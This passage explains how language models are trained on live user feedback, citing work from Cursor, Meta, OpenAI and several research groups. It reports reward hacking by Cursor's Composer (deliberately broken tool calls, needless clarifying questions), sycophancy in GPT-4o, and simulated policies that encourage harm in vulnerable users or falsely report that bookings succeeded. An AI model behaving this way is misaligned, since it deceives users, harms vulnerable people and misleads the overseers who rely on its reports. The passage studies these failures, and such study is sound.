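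Acceptance is easy to inflate, however. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimizing its Copilot assistant for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to count how many accepted characters stay in the code.

The user's finished code can also be the training target. In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), software at Tencent records the code before and after the cursor when the policy makes a suggestion. Once the user has moved on, the software extracts the code now between those two passages. A language model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, and the policy learns to produce it. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

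All these signals come from an unrepresentative sample. On Meta's chatbot, users give a heart to about one message in 1,000, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. Follow-up messages are more common, but in one collection of about 20,000 real conversations, about 6,000 ended after a single response. Those users may have got what they needed or given up, and the logs look the same in both cases.

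### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor later extended this approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens of interactions with it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
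3. Training updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automated tests and replaces the old one if it shows no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the samples are almost entirely on-policy. The reward is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

Cursor evaluated Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Edits by the new version remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor did not publish sample sizes or margins of error. It also did not compare the result with an equal amount of extra training on simulated coding tasks, so the added benefit of training on feedback from real users is unmeasured.

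Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Training penalized other failures but not broken calls, which made broken calls relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

The other exploit was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a lower score by asking a question instead of writing code. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too often. Composer put off risky edits by asking questions, and its rate of editing fell. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

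In both cases, the model increased its reward by avoiding judgement. The Tab reward was designed to allow this because making no suggestion is often the right choice for autocomplete, but an agent given a task should usually attempt it.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for such exploits, but argue that real users make them harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but users who need working code are "less forgiving", so each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report.

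The argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and that the developer records. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both exploits arose because the reward didn't. Real users make exploits easier to discover, but the developer still has to look for them. Cursor caught the needless questions by tracking how often the model edited code, which a developer could also do in a simulation.

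### Love reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a response. A heart is a much vaguer signal than an edit that stays in a program, but they chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

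The reward model, P[Love], was trained on a million responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart. It took up to ten turns of the conversation as input and predicted whether the next response would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on three reward models at once. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

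| Weight on P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Because hearts are rare, these percentages are based on small counts. A million responses received about 1,000 hearts at the baseline, 1,097 at the lower weight and 1,280 at the higher weight. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger.

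The main visible change was a more cheerful tone. At the higher weight, the model also began to end conversations for no reason, in some cases with a goodbye on every turn. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, and the policy produced more farewells. Responses from both trained versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions as those from the baseline.

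P[Love] was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which should discourage misplaced farewells.

The link between hearts and continued use is also too weak to justify much optimization for hearts. A user whose share of hearted responses was 10 percentage points higher had 8% better odds of staying active. The 28% increase raised the average share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of that size would improve the odds by about 0.02%.

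### Targeting users who can be influenced

Saying goodbye exploits a habit that many users share, but a policy might also learn which individual users it can influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

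The experiments started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training. In each round, language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which were used to train the policy with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the policy encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In a booking task where the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

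In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harm with these users and behave properly with everyone else, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough for training to reward harmful behavior. Suppose these users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of honest advice 70% of the time. If everyone gets honest advice, average approval is 69.4%. Switching to harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% raises it to 70.4%. Training rewards the switch because approval among the other users doesn't fall, and a developer who watches only the average would see a slight improvement.

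The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and discouraged bookings instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

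Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward harm and chose situations where they expected problems. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real people. Hired annotators are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about them, although their labels can also reward sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

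Less than six months later, real users encountered a milder form of the problem in GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

- On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o.
- By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage.
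- On April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

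Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Meta's more aggressive experiment, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI did not publish its weights or a test of each change alone, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Its account also does not describe the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

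OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A/B tests suggested the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured something close to the training reward. OpenAI's standard measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval should do well on all of these, even if its advice is bad.

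OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to expert testers' impressions, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce even small updates.

### Learning from what users write

Users' replies often contain details about what went wrong that a thumbs-down lacks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses these replies without turning them into ratings. Its method, self-distillation, relies on the model's ability to do better once it has read the complaint.

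Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. The software adds the objection to the original prompt as a hint, then has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its old answer. Each token's advantage is

A = ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

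If the hint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma's advantage is ln 0.1, or −2.3. The probability of "YES" might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, for an advantage of +0.05. A policy-gradient update then makes the comma less likely and "YES" slightly more likely when no hint is present. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

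Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from real conversations. They used a collection selected for signs of feedback and, separately, a random sample of the same size.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Instruction following, IFEval (%) | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
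| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, but they needed no ratings or reward model. Imitating the logged answers would not have produced them. That approach lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 46.1%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged responses, so this experiment tested the value of users' replies rather than of fresh samples. The researchers tested the online version with simulated users who had fixed preferences, such as short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained policy won more than 85% of comparisons with the original policy. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preference, the policy soon adapted.

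#### Separating corrections from personal taste

A model that learns from a user's whole message can end up applying that user's preferences to everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts and train on them selectively. They label a part "Fix" if it asks for something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a correct date. A "Spec" is a compatible preference that a valid answer could leave out, such as an analogy from cooking. Everything else is "Null", including unrelated requests and unclear remarks.

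Two small sets of added weights learn from the useful parts. The first learns the Fixes by self-distillation and writes the default answer. The second learns from the Specs to recognize when an answer needs refinement. It reads the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or gives instructions for one revision. Null parts have no effect.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation from whole messages. Learning when not to intervene was particularly important. Without examples where the right decision was to leave the answer alone, a second model, Ministral3-14B, fell from 69.7% to 57.6% on IFEval.

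Feedback from real users was harder to use than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant, specific, diagnostic and actionable. In the simulated data, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met all four criteria, compared with 50.4% in the real data. Matching the two sets for type of task changed the figures only slightly, to 96.7% and 54.0%. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how quickly a live system would learn.

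A live user also normally sees one attempt at a task, whereas methods such as GRPO compare several. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) addresses this by having the agent generate more attempts internally and score them using the user's feedback. The user doesn't need to give any more ratings, but errors in the agent's scores can affect what it learns.

### When a model improves and when it decays

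Few experiments follow this kind of learning for long. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations in which small models worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. Most used a 600-million-parameter model and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new shopping tasks after 14 days, for each way of deciding which attempts counted as successes.

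| Basis for choosing training examples | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| Model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| Model's own judgement, with the user's comments | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

When models judged themselves, they improved for about a week and then declined. In a separate set of runs that lasted a year, models that also received the user's comments averaged 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

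Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights to make the decision from only the request and the user's reaction. This worked badly when users were polite. One simulated shopper who had received nothing warmly thanked the assistant "for trying" and left, and the separate model scored this as a complete success. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from such examples on the first night.

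An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. They yielded only about two usable examples a day, and Kongsilp did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

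Even when users' reactions were read correctly, they were a poor training signal if the users didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. They sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had not made, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures. The larger model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its completion rate, to 13%, probably because most successes came from one type of task.

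Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because every run began at about the same level. Seven of the runs that used a separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

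These models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the main skill the models learned in the shop was completing a purchase. Larger models trained on bigger batches should be less vulnerable to a single bad example, but users' limited knowledge is a problem for models of any size. A programmer can run an edit and remove it if it fails, so Cursor's signal contains some evidence about correctness, while someone who reacts to a medical answer with a heart may have no way to check it. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's judgment only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

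### The costs and risks of a live loop

Real users bring problems that a developer might not think to simulate. Jackson and colleagues note that a coding environment is much easier to imitate than the person directing the work. Collecting feedback from users also saves most of the money that would go to annotators. At two minutes per judgement and $20 an hour, 100,000 labels from paid annotators would cost about $67,000. But at one heart per 1,000 messages, Meta needed around 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. Only developers with high-traffic products can train on such a rare signal, and they still pay for data processing, monitoring and tests.

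Rare signals are also easier to manipulate. If a million messages normally earn 1,000 hearts, 100 people who each add 10 more would double the total. A campaign about one political topic or product would need far fewer people. Users can also manipulate training through their written replies, by repeatedly steering the model towards unsafe answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from hostile feedback. Limiting each account's influence and checking for sudden changes in feedback on each topic would help, but would not stop a group that works slowly through many accounts.

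Privacy is a problem even when the feedback is a single click, because the developer has to keep the conversation the click refers to. The richest sources of feedback can be the most sensitive. Many heart reactions come from personal conversations, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o incident that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a code editor, the text may be an employer's confidential work.

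The privacy risk depends on the training method. *Echo* trains a model to reproduce code that users wrote, so the model can memorize private text directly. Self-distillation uses the user's message as a hint and trains on the assistant's response, but that response may also repeat private details. Kongsilp's design is meant to keep the data and training on the user's device, which protects privacy but would prevent developers from seeing the model start to degrade.

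Pressing a heart to say thank you is not the same as agreeing to help train a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance in the use of such data. Asking for permission clearly, and separately from the rating button, would meet part of that demand. It would also make the sample less representative, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Consent matters for releases too, because users of a model that is continually updated on their feedback are testing each new version. OpenAI's optional early trial at least lets people choose whether to be testers.

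Frequent releases leave less time to find slow or subtle faults. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognize GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a five-hour cycle would produce nine or ten versions in that time. Quick tests are also unreliable when the signal is rare. Detecting a 2% change in Meta's rate of hearts would take about 40 million prompts for each version. If developers compare each release only with the one before it, they can miss a series of small declines, so they also need to compare new versions with a fixed older one. A short cycle does allow faster repairs.
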